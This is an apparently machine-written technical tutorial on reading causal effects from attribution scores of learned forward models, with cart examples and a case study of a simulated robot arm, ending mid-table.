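# Feature attribution for learned forward models: reading causal effects from a model's predictions, and where the readings mislead

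## Forward models, attribution scores and causal effects

A forward model is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. The system might be a robot arm or a cart on a track. Its state is a list of numbers that describe it at one moment, usually positions and velocities, and an action is something a controller does to it, such as applying a torque to a joint. Engineers build forward models mainly for planning, because they can use a good one to test an action on a computer before trying it on the real system.

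Feature attribution methods explain an output of a trained model by assigning each input an attribution score, a number for how much that input contributed to the output. For a forward model, a score might mean that the torque on the elbow contributed 3 cm to the predicted position of the hand. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error) often read such a score as a causal effect in the system being modeled, here the arm itself. This reading is sometimes correct, but it depends on several conditions that can't be checked from the score alone.

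### Training on recorded transitions

A forward model is fitted to recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state, the action that followed and the state one time step later. For a simple system, fitting the model is ordinary regression. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard linear form s' = As + Ba, where s is the state, a the action and s' the next state. Least squares finds the coefficient matrices A and B that minimize the one-step prediction error. When the system is not linear, a neural network replaces A and B.

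Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, describe a typical way to build a forward model. They had simulated walking and swimming robots take random actions from varied starting positions and recorded the results as single transitions. They then rescaled the variables so that positions and velocities counted equally, and trained a network to minimise the squared prediction error. The network predicts the change in state rather than the next state, because the two states are so alike over a short time step that the action seems to have hardly any effect. They also tested the model several steps ahead by feeding it its own outputs, which produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence that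 the real environment produced. The distinction is useful because errors can build up in a rollout.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a forward model comes partly from the study of movement. Nerve signals are slow, so sensory feedback helps only towards the end of a fast arm reach. In *Internal models in the cerebellum* (1998), Wolpert, Miall and Kawato proposed that the cerebellum compensates with a forward model. It would take in the arm's current state and a copy of the outgoing motor command, and estimate the new state with almost no delay. They conceded that there was not yet direct evidence for this.

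Engineers already had artificial forward models. Jordan and Jacobs (1989), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, define a forward model as a network that learns the transformation from the controller's quantities, such as a robot's joint angles or torques, to the task's, such as the position of the robot's hand. They treat learning this model as a case of system identification, the engineering term for estimating a model of a system from its recorded behaviour.

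Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea at about the same time. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presents Dyna, a scheme in which an agent alternates between real experience and imagined experience from a learned forward model. Sutton tried it on a 6-by-9 maze. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the agent had generally found the best route by its fourth trip, far sooner than an agent that learned from real steps alone.

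Sutton called this forward model a "world model", and the name is still common in reinforcement learning, especially for models that predict images or internal variables. Zhu notes that people now also apply the name to video generators and to systems that predict observations and actions together. The kind of attribution discussed here needs a world model in the narrower sense, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

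An inverse model infers which action took the system from one state to another, and a policy chooses which action to take now. The forward model is the natural one to use when looking for causes, because its inputs come before its outputs in time, so the outputs cannot influence the inputs. Cibula, Kerzel and Farkaš (2024), in *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm*, accordingly call the forward model causal and the inverse model non-causal. The two models also differ in practice. Many actions can bring about the same change, whereas *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016) points out that one state and one action lead to one next state, up to noise.

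### A cart and its Jacobian

Take a cart on a frictionless track, with position x, velocity v and push u. Time advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the cart obeys two equations:

x' = x + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1u

A cart at position 2 with velocity 1 and a push of 3 will be at position 2.1 with velocity 1.3 one step later. Suppose for now that a forward model has learned the cart's equations of motion exactly. Its Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives of every predicted variable with respect to every input. Each entry gives the change in one prediction per unit change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

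| | x | v | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| v' | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A causal graph is a drawing with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual fuller definition, the structural causal model, which adds an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. Each nonzero entry in the table corresponds to an arrow in the graph, so the cart's graph has arrows from x to x', from v to x', from v to v' and from u to v'.

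There is no arrow from the push to the next position because the push moves the cart only by changing its velocity, which takes another step to affect position. Substituting the equations into themselves gives a position of x + 0.2v + 0.01u after two steps. The total effect of the first push on that position, along all paths, is therefore 0.01 per unit. Its direct effect, with the intermediate velocity held fixed, is zero. The one-step table omits the effect through velocity, so someone who looked only at that table could wrongly conclude that the push never affects position.

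A trained network's derivatives are almost never exactly zero. Where the true table has a 0, the network might give 0.004. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) therefore draws an arrow only where the absolute derivative exceeds a threshold. But a threshold can also remove real effects. With time steps of a thousandth of a second, the cart's true entries of 0.1 would shrink to 0.001, and a threshold of 0.01 would delete the arrow from push to velocity. If the network predicts the change in state, as in the recipe of Nagabandi and colleagues, the two entries of 1 are missing from its Jacobian, and the analyst has to add them back before reading the graph.

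The cart's equations are linear, so its table is the same in every state. With a second cart on the track, the table would vary by state, because a push on one cart affects the other only while the two touch. An influence that is active only in particular states is called a local dependency. The Jacobian can show this influence because it is computed at a single state, but a table averaged over a long recording in which the carts rarely touch may shrink it to almost nothing.

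A derivative measures how sensitive a prediction is to an input. Many attribution methods instead measure how much an input contributed to the prediction compared with a reference input, often called a baseline. In the example above, if the reference is a cart at rest with no push, the current velocity contributes 1 to the predicted velocity of 1.3 and the push contributes 0.3. If the push were zero, its contribution would also be zero, but the derivative with respect to the push would still be 0.1. The contributions add up in this example, but when inputs interact, each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs switch from their reference values to their actual values. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders. Analysts usually lay out the scores from any of these methods as an attribution map, a table with inputs on one axis and predicted state variables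 on the other.

### What people want from the scores

One aim is to shrink the state, since a robot may record dozens of variables, many of them useless for its task. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) uses conditional independence tests to find which state variables and actions influence which variables at the next step, and derives a smaller state from the result. Cibula and colleagues aim to do the same with attribution scores, and propose removing the state variables that no action can affect. This rule could remove a variable the model needs. If the cart's track had a slope, for example, no push would change the slope, but a model without it would mispredict the velocity whenever the slope varied.

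Forward models are also used for exploration, though the link to attribution is looser here. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018), an overview, describes agents that receive an extra reward based on the forward model's prediction error, which draws them towards situations that the model predicts badly. This reward uses a single error value for the whole prediction. Attribution scores could in principle also show which influences the model has and has not learned.

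People also want to explain single predictions, such as why a model predicts that the arm will hit the cup, and to check what a model has learned. Checking is easiest when the right answer is known. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses a falling object, whose position and velocity follow known equations, much like the cart's, so the causal graph estimated from the model can be compared with the correct one.

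An attribution score is the right sort of evidence for explaining a prediction or checking a model, because both tasks are about the model. But deciding which variables to drop or where to explore requires an answer that is true of the system the model predicts.

### The model is not the system

An attribution score describes the model, but the reader usually wants to know about the system. Cibula and colleagues acknowledge that they study the trained model as a proxy for the environment, and warn that a strong relationship between an action and a state variable is not always causal. A score describes the system directly only in special cases. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), for instance, takes its Jacobians from the simulator's own step function rather than from a learned model, so they describe the simulated system itself.

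Accurate prediction does not close the gap, as the cart shows. Suppose that an operator always brakes in proportion to speed, so that in every recorded transition u = −2v. Then three different models fit the velocity data perfectly:

- v' = v + 0.1u
- v' = 0.8v
- v' = −0.4u

The three models' derivatives with respect to the push are 0.1, 0 and −0.4. The last model predicts that pushing a resting cart forwards sends it backwards. More data from the same operator would never expose the mistake, because the models disagree only about situations this operator never creates.

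An intervention would expose it. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, as when someone pushes the resting cart. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Oh separates association, or what seeing X reveals about Y, from intervention, or what happens to Y if someone does X. A forward model trained on recordings learns associations, which match the effects of interventions only if the recordings and the training were suitable.

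Interventions also reveal confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. For example, a laboratory timer might trigger the pushes and also brighten a lamp whose brightness is part of the state vector. Push and brightness then vary together, so a forward model may well use the push to predict the brightness, and the attribution map will then show a contribution from the push to the lamp. If someone pushes the cart by hand, ignoring the timer, the lamp does not respond. The timer is the confounder, and the lamp is a distractor, an observed variable that the agent's actions do not affect.

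Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, measured this problem in simulated control tasks. They added 50 distractors to the true state variables, some built to resemble real ones and others to drift along with the progress of the task. They then trained a forward model on recorded behaviour and ranked all the variables by the average size of their derivatives with respect to the action. On four tasks, roughly half of the variables this selected were distractors. That is well above chance, since true variables made up only 9 to 23 per cent of the total. But on a reaching task, an agent that learned from the selected variables scored only 5, against 925 for an agent given exactly the true ones. Selecting variables by randomising the actions and testing which variables responded gave a score of 929.

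Confounding cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues switched a hidden common cause on and off. On a scale where 1 is a perfect selection, the derivative ranking scored 0.46 with the confounder and only 0.56 without it, while a simple measure of statistical dependence scored 0.92 without the confounder. One possible reason can be seen in the cart, whose position has a one-step derivative of zero with respect to the push. A derivative ranking would therefore place the position below any distractor that the network wrongly predicts will respond even slightly to the push.

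## A first example: an attribution map of a simulated robot arm

Cibula and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on a simulated robot arm, from collecting data to reading causal effects from an attribution map. Their study is a good first example because they describe how the arm moved during the recordings, so a reader can often work out what a score should be.

### The arm and the data

The arm was a simulated KUKA LBR iiwa, an industrial robot with seven joints, numbered 0 to 6, with a magnet attached to its tip. Most of the data came from motor babbling, in which a robot makes random movements and records the results, much as young infants do.

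The first experiment used only the arm. In each of 500,000 steps, the simulator drew a random posture, moved the arm towards it and recorded the seven joint angles and the position of the tip. The second experiment added a cube on a table and ran for 4,000 episodes of 500 steps each. Whenever the arm held nothing, a script steered it to the cube. The arm picked up the cube with the magnet, carried it at random for a while, dropped it and then moved at random empty-handed.

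The state in the second experiment was 23 numbers: nine for the cube's position, rotation and colour, seven for the joint angles, six for the position and rotation of the tip, and one for whether the magnet was on. There were eight actions, one for each joint and one for switching the magnet.

The forward model was an ordinary feed-forward network with several output heads, each a separate final part of the network that predicts one group of variables, such as the cube's position. Training minimised the sum of the heads' squared errors, weighted equally. In the first experiment the model's average error was 6.9 mm for the tip and 0.0034 radians, or about a fifth of a degree, for the joint angles. Over rollouts of ten steps, the joint-angle error grew linearly, although the authors had expected it to grow exponentially.

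### From the model to the map

Cibula and colleagues used Deep SHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values for a neural network, to get attribution scores from the second experiment's model. They applied it to 200 recorded transitions and got, for each transition, the contribution of every action to every predicted variable. They averaged the sizes of these contributions to make the attribution map, which has a row for each action and a column for each state variable. For some pairs of action and variable, they also plotted the contribution against the value of the action, with one point per transition.

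According to the attribution map, the action of joint 6 affected nothing, not even the joint's own angle. All the other actions affected most of the cube's variables, but none affected its colour, so the researchers suggested removing colour from the state. The magnet's action was usually zero, but it contributed strongly to the cube's height when the magnet switched.

The columns of such a map have different units. A score of 0.05 means 5 cm in a position column but about 3 degrees in an angle column. Scores are therefore comparable within a column, but across columns only if the analyst has rescaled the variables.

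### The action is a difference between angles

Cibula and colleagues define the joint part of an action as the change in joint angles from one step to the next:

a = θ' − θ

Here θ is the list of the seven current angles and θ' is the list one step later. It follows that θ' = θ + a, so each joint's next angle is its current angle plus its own action, and the other joints' actions contribute nothing. This would be true even if a shove or a faulty motor had moved the arm, because the data would still record the resulting movement as an action. The strong effect of joint 0's action on joint 0's angle in the plots therefore shows that the network has learned to add the action to the current angle.

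The inverse models from the first experiment illustrate how easy this arithmetic is. A network that received both the old and the new angles recovered the action with an average error of 0.0003 radians, since it only had to subtract. Without the new angles, the best version had an error of 0.048 radians, more than 150 times as large.

A common alternative in robotics, as the authors mention, is to record the controller's target posture as the action. A score would then partly reflect how well the motors carry out a command. *Neurosymbolic Causally-Grounded Perception-Action Architecture for Artificial Embodied Agents*, a master's thesis by Cibula (2026), shows how hard it can be to predict the movement a command produces. Its actions are commands to a simulated muscle. One small network predicts the change in a joint angle from the command, and another predicts the new angle from the old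 angle and the change. Given the true change, the second network reached a mean squared error of 0.00008 in training. The first network's error on test data was 0.53. Chained together, the two networks missed the new angle by 0.55 radians on average, barely better than the 0.61 radians from assuming that the joint stays where it is.

The thesis used a different simulated body and a very simple model, so its numbers don't apply to the arm. But the arm study's definition of an action leaves out the uncertain causal step, from command to movement. The scores for the tip are more informative than those for the joint angles, because the network had to learn the arm's geometry, which determines how the tip's position depends on the angles.

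### The joint that never moved

The reading for joint 6 can't be true of the arm, because by definition any change in the joint's action changes its angle by the same amount. Joint 6 also has the widest range of the seven joints, about 175 degrees either way, and turning it rotates the magnet and anything hanging from it.

This is probably because joint 6 hardly moved in the data. If its action is zero in every transition, including those that supply the reference input, its contribution is zero however strong its effect would be if it moved. In the first experiment, the simulator drew random postures for all seven joints, so a map of the same arm made from that data would presumably give joint 6 a high score for its own angle.

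Cibula and colleagues interpret the score this way, as a sign that the simulation didn't use joint 6. In *Low-level causality in a robotic sensorimotor behavior*, a shorter paper on the same task, Cibula and Farkaš write more exactly that the joint "is not used in the sampled observation data". But looking at the recorded actions would have shown this without a forward model. Someone who took the score as a fact about the arm might drop joint 6 from the controller, which would then have one fewer way to rotate the cube.

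*Robotic Manipulation Task Solving Using Cognitively-Inspired Causal Learning* (Cibula, 2024), a draft of the bachelor's thesis behind the study, hypothesises that the trained models contain knowledge about both the environment and the arm's task. That seems right, and it is a problem for causal readings because the map doesn't separate knowledge about the task, which the score for joint 6 reflects, from knowledge about the environment.

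### Colour as a control

The cube's colour served as a control. The simulation chose it at random at the start of each episode and kept it until the end, so no action could affect it. The method passed this test. For example, in the plot for joint 2 and the blue component of the colour, the contributions cluster around zero.

The colour test was easy, though, because the network only had to copy the colour from input to output, and the actions gave no information about the random colours. A variable that changes over time and happens to vary with the actions is much harder to reject. Some of the distractors that caused errors in Liu and colleagues' derivative ranking were of this kind. Deep SHAP might have handled them better, but the colour test doesn't show whether it would.

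The suggestion to remove colour from the state was also sound in this case, but the map alone doesn't justify it. The model has 31 inputs, 23 for the state and eight for the actions, and the map has rows only for the actions. So it can't show whether colour influences any other variable, as the slope of a track influences a cart's velocity. An analyst who wanted to shrink the state would also need the rows for the state variables.

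### The arm and the cube

Joint 0 contributes strongly to the cube's position along the x-axis. This effect is real while the magnet holds the cube, because the cube then moves with the arm. When the cube lies on the table, moving a joint doesn't affect it unless the arm hits it. The influence is a local dependency, and an average over 200 mixed transitions doesn't show when it is active.

The script steers the arm towards the cube, so the joint actions are correlated with the cube's position even before the arm touches anything. If the cube lies to the left, for example, the arm swings left. A perfectly trained network wouldn't need to infer the cube's current position from the actions, because that position is also an input, but an imperfect one may still do so, and some of the score for joint 0 could come from this. The random movements after each drop should weaken the correlation, since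 they don't depend on where the cube is.

One could check this by separately scoring the transitions in which the magnet is off, the cube is at rest, and the arm is far from it. The true effect of every joint on the cube is zero in those transitions, so any nonzero score would be an error in either the model or the attribution method.

### The magnet

Cibula and colleagues explain the magnet's contribution to the cube's height by noting that the arm lifts the cube after the magnet turns on, and that the cube drops when the magnet turns off. Switching the magnet off does cause the drop. It is less clear that switching it on causes the lift, because the magnet only holds the cube. The arm raises the cube because the task requires carrying it around. If the arm kept still after the magnet came on, the cube would stay on the table.

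The magnet also shows why plots are useful as well as a map. Suppose it switched five times in each 500-step episode. A random sample of 200 transitions would then contain about two switches. If each switch changed the predicted height by 20 cm, the magnet's average score over the sample would be 2 mm, less than the score of a joint that contributed 5 mm at every step. In the map, the magnet would look like a minor influence. The plot would show the two large contributions, but two points are not much to base a conclusion on. A sample with more switches would have been better for this question.

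### How far the authors go

Cibula and colleagues interpreted the map from what they knew about the task, rather than scoring it against a correct causal graph. The right answer was fairly clear in advance for the readings they single out. This gives some reassurance that the method works in easy cases, but it doesn't show how often the other cells are wrong. They could have measured the error rate in a simulator by returning to a recorded state, changing a single action and seeing which variables responded. CREST, the method that inspired the study, does intervene on variables in a simulator. They could also have compared the model's predictions for the tip with the arm's known geometry.

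They warn only in brackets that a strong relationship isn't always causal, and elsewhere they are less careful. In the abstract they write that the analysis "reveals the low-level causal effects" of individual variables, which is more than the evidence supports.

### What the group did next

In later work the group used a forward model for planning instead of attribution. Cibula, Malinovská and Kerzel (2025), in *Towards Bio-Inspired Robotic Trajectory Planning via Self-Supervised RNN*, trained new forward and inverse models for the arm without a cube, with errors of 1.1 mm for the tip and 0.0006 radians for the joint angles. They then used both to train a planner. The planner generates a path, the inverse model infers the action for each step, and the forward model predicts where that action would lead. The gap between the generated and predicted paths is part of the error the planner is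 trained to reduce.

In *Self-Supervised Bio-Inspired Robotic Trajectory Planning with Obstacle Avoidance*, Krupa, Cibula and Malinovská (2026) added an obstacle and found that larger planners exploited this arrangement. The planned paths oscillated in safe regions where the next state was easy to predict, which kept the error low, and then jumped towards the goal. Extra training measures reduced the problem, but the arm's actual paths still diverged from the planned ones. Krupa and colleagues conclude that the planners had learned the models' approximation of the dynamics instead of the simulator's dynamics. An attribution map of the same forward model would also describe that approximation.

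The forward model was least accurate during contact, with a joint-angle error of 0.057 radians in collisions, against 0.015 with no obstacle present. This is odd, because Krupa and colleagues also define the action as the change in joint angles, and adding that change to the old angle shouldn't be harder in a collision. Perhaps some of the recorded actions were commanded changes that the obstacle kept the arm from completing.

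In *Causally Grounded Perception-Action Architecture for Embodied Agents*, a short outline of a master's thesis project, Cibula argues that purely neural models lack transparency and reliability, and proposes a structural causal model instead. For the version tested in the thesis, Cibula draws the causal graph by hand and trains a small network for each predicted variable. The graph can be read without an attribution method, but its arrows are assumptions, and Cibula calls the experiment "deliberately weaker than full causal discovery".

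The thesis also uses the model to choose actions that should bring the joint to a target angle. The average distance between the target and the angle the model predicted fell from 0.85 radians with random actions to 0.20 with chosen ones. Cibula warns that errors in the model could make the chosen actions look more accurate than they would be in the real environment.

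## Deciding which causal question the scores should answer

The score of zero for joint 6 described the recordings accurately, but not the arm. It may also have been wrong about the network, which might respond strongly to a movement of joint 6 that no recording contains. An attribution score can describe the trained function, the statistical relation between two variables in the data, or the system's response to an intervention. An analyst has to decide which of these the score should describe before choosing a method, because the scores can differ, even in sign.

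### Three answers about one push

For the operator who always brakes at u = −2v, the true equation, v' = v + 0.1u, and the false one, v' = −0.4u, fit the recordings equally well. The change in the next velocity per unit of push depends on the question:

| What the score describes | If the model is v' = v + 0.1u | If the model is v' = −0.4u |
|---|---|---|
| The trained function | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| The relation in the data | −0.4 | −0.4 |
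| The real cart's response | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The −0.4 in the data comes from the operator's habit of pushing against the cart's motion, so a backward push is a sign that the cart is moving forwards. Since v = −0.5u, the next velocity is −0.5u + 0.1u = −0.4u.

Shapley values come in versions that correspond to these questions. To compute one, an analyst must fill in values for the inputs not yet switched to their actual values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this and argue that the right choice depends on the application. Drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones gives scores that are true to the model, while drawing values that usually accompany the known ones gives scores that are true to the data.

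Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add a third way, which draws the unknown inputs from the values they would take if someone set the known inputs by intervention. Suppose a model has temperature and season as inputs but uses only temperature to predict bike rentals. The version that is true to the model gives the season no credit. The causal version gives it some, because the season changes the temperature. If the model instead used only the season, the causal version would give the temperature no credit, because heating the air doesn't change the season. The version that is true to the data would give the ignored input credit in both cases. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce identical input data but require different causal explanations, so the analyst has to supply the causal graph.

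### When the answers agree

A forward model estimates what usually follows an action in a given state. According to Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, the same outcome would follow if someone imposed the action, provided that three conditions hold. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives essentially the same conditions.

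- **Consistency.** A recorded action must have the same effect as the same action imposed from outside. The arm study strains this condition, because its definition would count a shove as an action of the joints.
- **Positivity.** Every action of interest must have some chance of occurring in every state of interest. The braking operator violates this, since each speed comes with only one push.
- **No hidden confounding.** Once the recorded state is known, nothing else may influence both the choice of action and the next state.

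Hidden variables are harmless if they don't influence the choice of action. Suppose the cart carries a load of unknown mass. The forward model's prediction averages over the masses likely given the state and the push, whereas the effect of an imposed push averages over the masses likely given the state alone. The two averages are equal if the push gives no extra information about the mass, but differ if, for example, the operator can see the load and pushes heavy carts harder. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the general result in *WhatIf* for predictions based on the whole recorded history.

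Reading the effect of a state variable is usually harder, because nobody assigns positions and velocities at random. The other inputs have to account for every common cause of that variable and the outcome. It helps that the inputs come before the outputs. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, note that the causal graph can be fully recovered when all variables are observed, none affects another within a time step, and no influences cancel exactly. With slow sampling, one variable can affect another within a time step. If a pushed cart rings a bell before the next recording, for example, the model will show a direct arrow from the push to the bell.

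Even with ideal data, a score based on derivatives needs the model's derivatives to be accurate, not just its predictions. Suppose the true law is v' = v + 0.1u, where u is the push, and a network learns v' = v + 0.1u + 0.001 sin(1000u). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.001, but its derivative with respect to u swings between −0.9 and 1.1. The ripple would barely change a score that compares a push of 3 with no push, but it could give a derivative the wrong sign.

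When the question is about the trained function, the assumption of no confounding holds automatically, because the model's output depends only on the inputs it receives (Zhao, 2024, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*).

### From the Jacobian to the graph

If a causal graph has no arrow from an input to an output, the function for that output doesn't use the input. Changing the input while holding the others fixed therefore doesn't change the output, and the derivative of the output with respect to that input is zero everywhere.

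A zero derivative at a single point does not show that an input has no effect. A heater's power grows with the square of its voltage, so the next temperature might be T' = T + 0.1V². The derivative with respect to the voltage is 0.2V, which is zero when the heater is off, although any nonzero voltage would warm the room.

If the derivative of an output with respect to an input is zero everywhere, there is no arrow from that input to the output. With the other inputs held fixed, the difference between the outputs at any two values of the input is the integral of the derivative between those values, which is zero. Lachapelle and colleagues state this equivalence for functions with continuous derivatives. Continuity matters because the output could otherwise jump. For example, if a magnet turns on when a signal exceeds 0.5, the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, but the signal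 still controls the magnet.

An analyst can't check a derivative everywhere, so they check it at many recorded states. *Dynamic Sparsity* therefore treats the number of entries that are zero in every sample as an upper limit on the number of missing arrows. *Masked Gradient-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2019) averages the absolute derivative over the data and interprets a zero average as no arrow, assuming that every combination of values has some probability of occurring. Without the absolute value, the heater's derivative would average to zero over equal positive and negative voltages.

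All this concerns the causal graph of a function, which can differ from that of the cart it models. The model v' = 0.8v also fits the braking operator's data, but its graph has no arrow from the push to v', even though pushing the cart still changes its velocity.

### Partial dependence and the back-door criterion

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. If that input is a push, the analyst sets it to one value in every recorded state, runs the model and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the formula Pearl had derived for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. The plot therefore shows an average causal effect if the model is accurate and the other inputs meet Pearl's back-door criterion.

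The criterion requires that none of the other inputs be a consequence of the input in question, and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of arrows that connects the input to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the input; the remaining arrows can point in either direction. A common cause of the input and the outcome creates such a path, and including that cause among the other inputs usually blocks it.

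When the input in question is the action, a forward model meets the first part automatically, because the state comes before the action. It meets the second if the state contains everything that guided the choice of action. The cart's plot, calculated with the true equation, then has a slope of 0.1, even though the slope in the data is −0.4. With a learned model, the plot is only correct if the model's predictions are. If the operator never departs from the habit, most of the combinations of push and velocity used in the calculation are missing from the training data.

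Adding more state variables can make the scores less accurate as estimates of causal effects. Suppose an alarm sounds when the operator's shift is ending or when the track is wet, and the operator pushes harder at the end of a shift. If the data include the alarm but not the shift or the wetness, hard pushes will tend to go with dry tracks among the records with the alarm on. The model will then overestimate the effect of a hard push, because dry tracks are faster. The alarm is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes correlated. Zhao and Hastie give an abstract example with the same structure.

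They also recommend individual conditional expectation plots, which show a separate curve for each record. A local dependency, such as the push on a second cart, would show up as a few steep curves among many flat ones. They warn that neither kind of plot should replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Direct and total effects

Zhao and Hastie's example from Boston house prices shows how different direct and total effects can be. Across 506 areas, houses further from the city's employment centres tended to cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie held an area's other attributes fixed, such as its crime rate, their model predicted higher prices closer to the centres. They interpret the first pattern as the total effect of distance and the second as its direct effect.

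The cart's velocity similarly has both a direct and a total effect on the next velocity. The direct effect, with the push held fixed, is 1. If someone speeds up the cart before the operator reacts, the operator brakes harder, and the total effect is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the operator braked at u = −15v, the total effect would be −0.5. So the model v' = 0.8v correctly predicts what happens if the velocity changes and this operator responds as usual. It is no use for planning, because a different controller will choose the pushes. Planning requires the direct effects of the state and the action, from which the planner can calculate the consequences of its own choices.

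Heskes and colleagues show that Shapley values that are true to the model can represent only direct effects. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022) adds indirect effects for a robot that moves a lever, using a partial causal ordering that the researchers specified themselves. They report that the resulting explanations can agree better with human intuition. However, they explained a policy network, so the scores describe how the robot chooses actions rather than how the lever responds.

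### Effects that an average misses

Most forward models predict an average. A network that minimises squared error learns the mean of the next state given the current state and action, even if the actual outcomes vary widely around it. An action that changes only the spread of the outcomes will therefore appear to have no effect.

Suppose that a shaker jolts an object at random, and that the action a sets its strength:

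s' = s + aε

Here ε is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of s' is s for every action, so its derivative with respect to a is zero everywhere. The standard deviation of s' is |a|, so raising a from 1 to 3 triples the spread. A perfectly trained model of the mean would output s. Derivatives and Shapley values would both correctly show that this model's output doesn't depend on the action, and more data wouldn't help.

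The remedy is to have the model also predict the spread, and to compute attribution scores for that output. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses a model in which the action can change both the mean and the variance of each state variable. For the shaker, the variance is a² and its derivative is 2a, which would reveal the effect at any nonzero strength.

### Can affect and did affect

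Even a perfect model of the whole distribution can leave a causal question open. If the shaker's noise is symmetric, the settings a = 1 and a = −1 produce the same distribution of outcomes. But if the equation is right, switching from 1 to −1 on a particular occasion would have changed the outcome by −2ε, turning a jolt to the left into a jolt to the right.

A second shaker follows s' = s + |a|ε. It produces the same distribution as the first for every setting, but reversing the setting from 1 to −1 never changes the outcome. We can't distinguish the two shakers from recordings, because each occasion shows the outcome of only one setting. Yang and colleagues prove the general point with an example of the same form. Data on what happened can establish the average effect of switching actions, but not the effect on a particular occasion or how often a switch would have made things worse.

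The claim that an action can affect a variable is different from the claim that it did so in a particular case. Data with enough variation can support the first claim when the action changes the distribution of outcomes. The second claim also needs an assumption about what would have stayed the same under a different action. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, discuss one such assumption, comonotonicity, under which the noise moves the outcomes of all possible actions in the same direction. Assuming comonotonicity would lead us to choose the second shaker, which would be wrong if the first were the real one.

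Yang and colleagues instead have their proposed model infer the hidden physics and noise of a recorded transition, then reuse them for the alternative action. This also relies on an assumption about structure, and they describe planned experiments rather than results. With a simulator, one can get the answer directly by restoring the state and repeating the step with a different action and the same random seed. The problem also disappears if the system is deterministic and the state is complete, since no noise is left to vary. Even then, deciding whether an action was a cause of a particular outcome requires a definition of actual cause.

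### What the data can identify

Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Kori and Russo argue that each part of a causal world model needs its own guarantee of identifiability. For example, observational data alone generally don't determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, although in a forward model the order of time determines it.

Estimating the effect of actions mainly requires data in which the action varies when the state doesn't. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) warns that deterministic demonstrations mix up the physics with the demonstrator's hidden intentions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for linear systems with Gaussian noise. With no random variation in the action, the data determine only the combined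 effect of the system and its controller, like the 0.8 for the cart. Any amount of variation makes the separate effects identifiable in principle, but if the random part of the action has a standard deviation of σ, a model's squared error on freely varied actions can still be 1/σ² times its squared error on the recorded behaviour. At σ = 0.1, that is a factor of 100. Training may not usually produce errors this large, but in the paper's simulations, models trained with little variation predicted recorded behaviour well and alternative actions badly.

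Causal effects are also harder to read when the model has to learn its own state variables, for instance from images. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training recovers the state and its dynamics up to a rotation. Recovering a rotated state is enough for many kinds of planning, but not for reading a causal graph. Rotating the cart's position and velocity by 45 degrees would produce two mixtures that each respond to a unit push by about 0.07, so the zero that showed the push has no direct effect on position would disappear.

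Liu, Huang and Shi give conditions under which a model recovers each variable separately, up to order and scale. The Jacobian then keeps its zeros, although the sizes of its other entries may change. But with d state variables, the conditions require 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. An action that never affects some variable directly can't meet this requirement, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cart, where the push doesn't affect the next position, or any system with distractors. Lachapelle and colleagues instead use such missing influences, showing that favouring a sparse graph during training can separate some or all of the variables, depending on the true graph.

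How the data were collected also matters for learning the state itself. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) found that a model could recover the state of a simulated reaching arm from data in which the arm moved at random in all directions, but not from data in which it pursued goals.

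## Collecting data that separate the effects of actions from coincidence

Recorded data can cause a forward model to learn the wrong effect for an action in two ways, which need different remedies. If the action never varies independently of the state, many different effects fit the data equally well. A wrong effect can even fit better than the right one when something unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome.

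### When the state determines the action

Suppose the state is a single number s, the true rule is s' = s + a, and the policy always plays a = −0.5s. From s = 4 the policy plays −2, and the next state is 2. Every recorded state is half the one before, so three rules fit perfectly:

| Rule | Prediction for s = 4, a = −2 | Prediction for s = 4, a = 1 | Derivative with respect to a |
|---|---|---|---|
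| s' = 0.5s | 2 | 2 | 0 |
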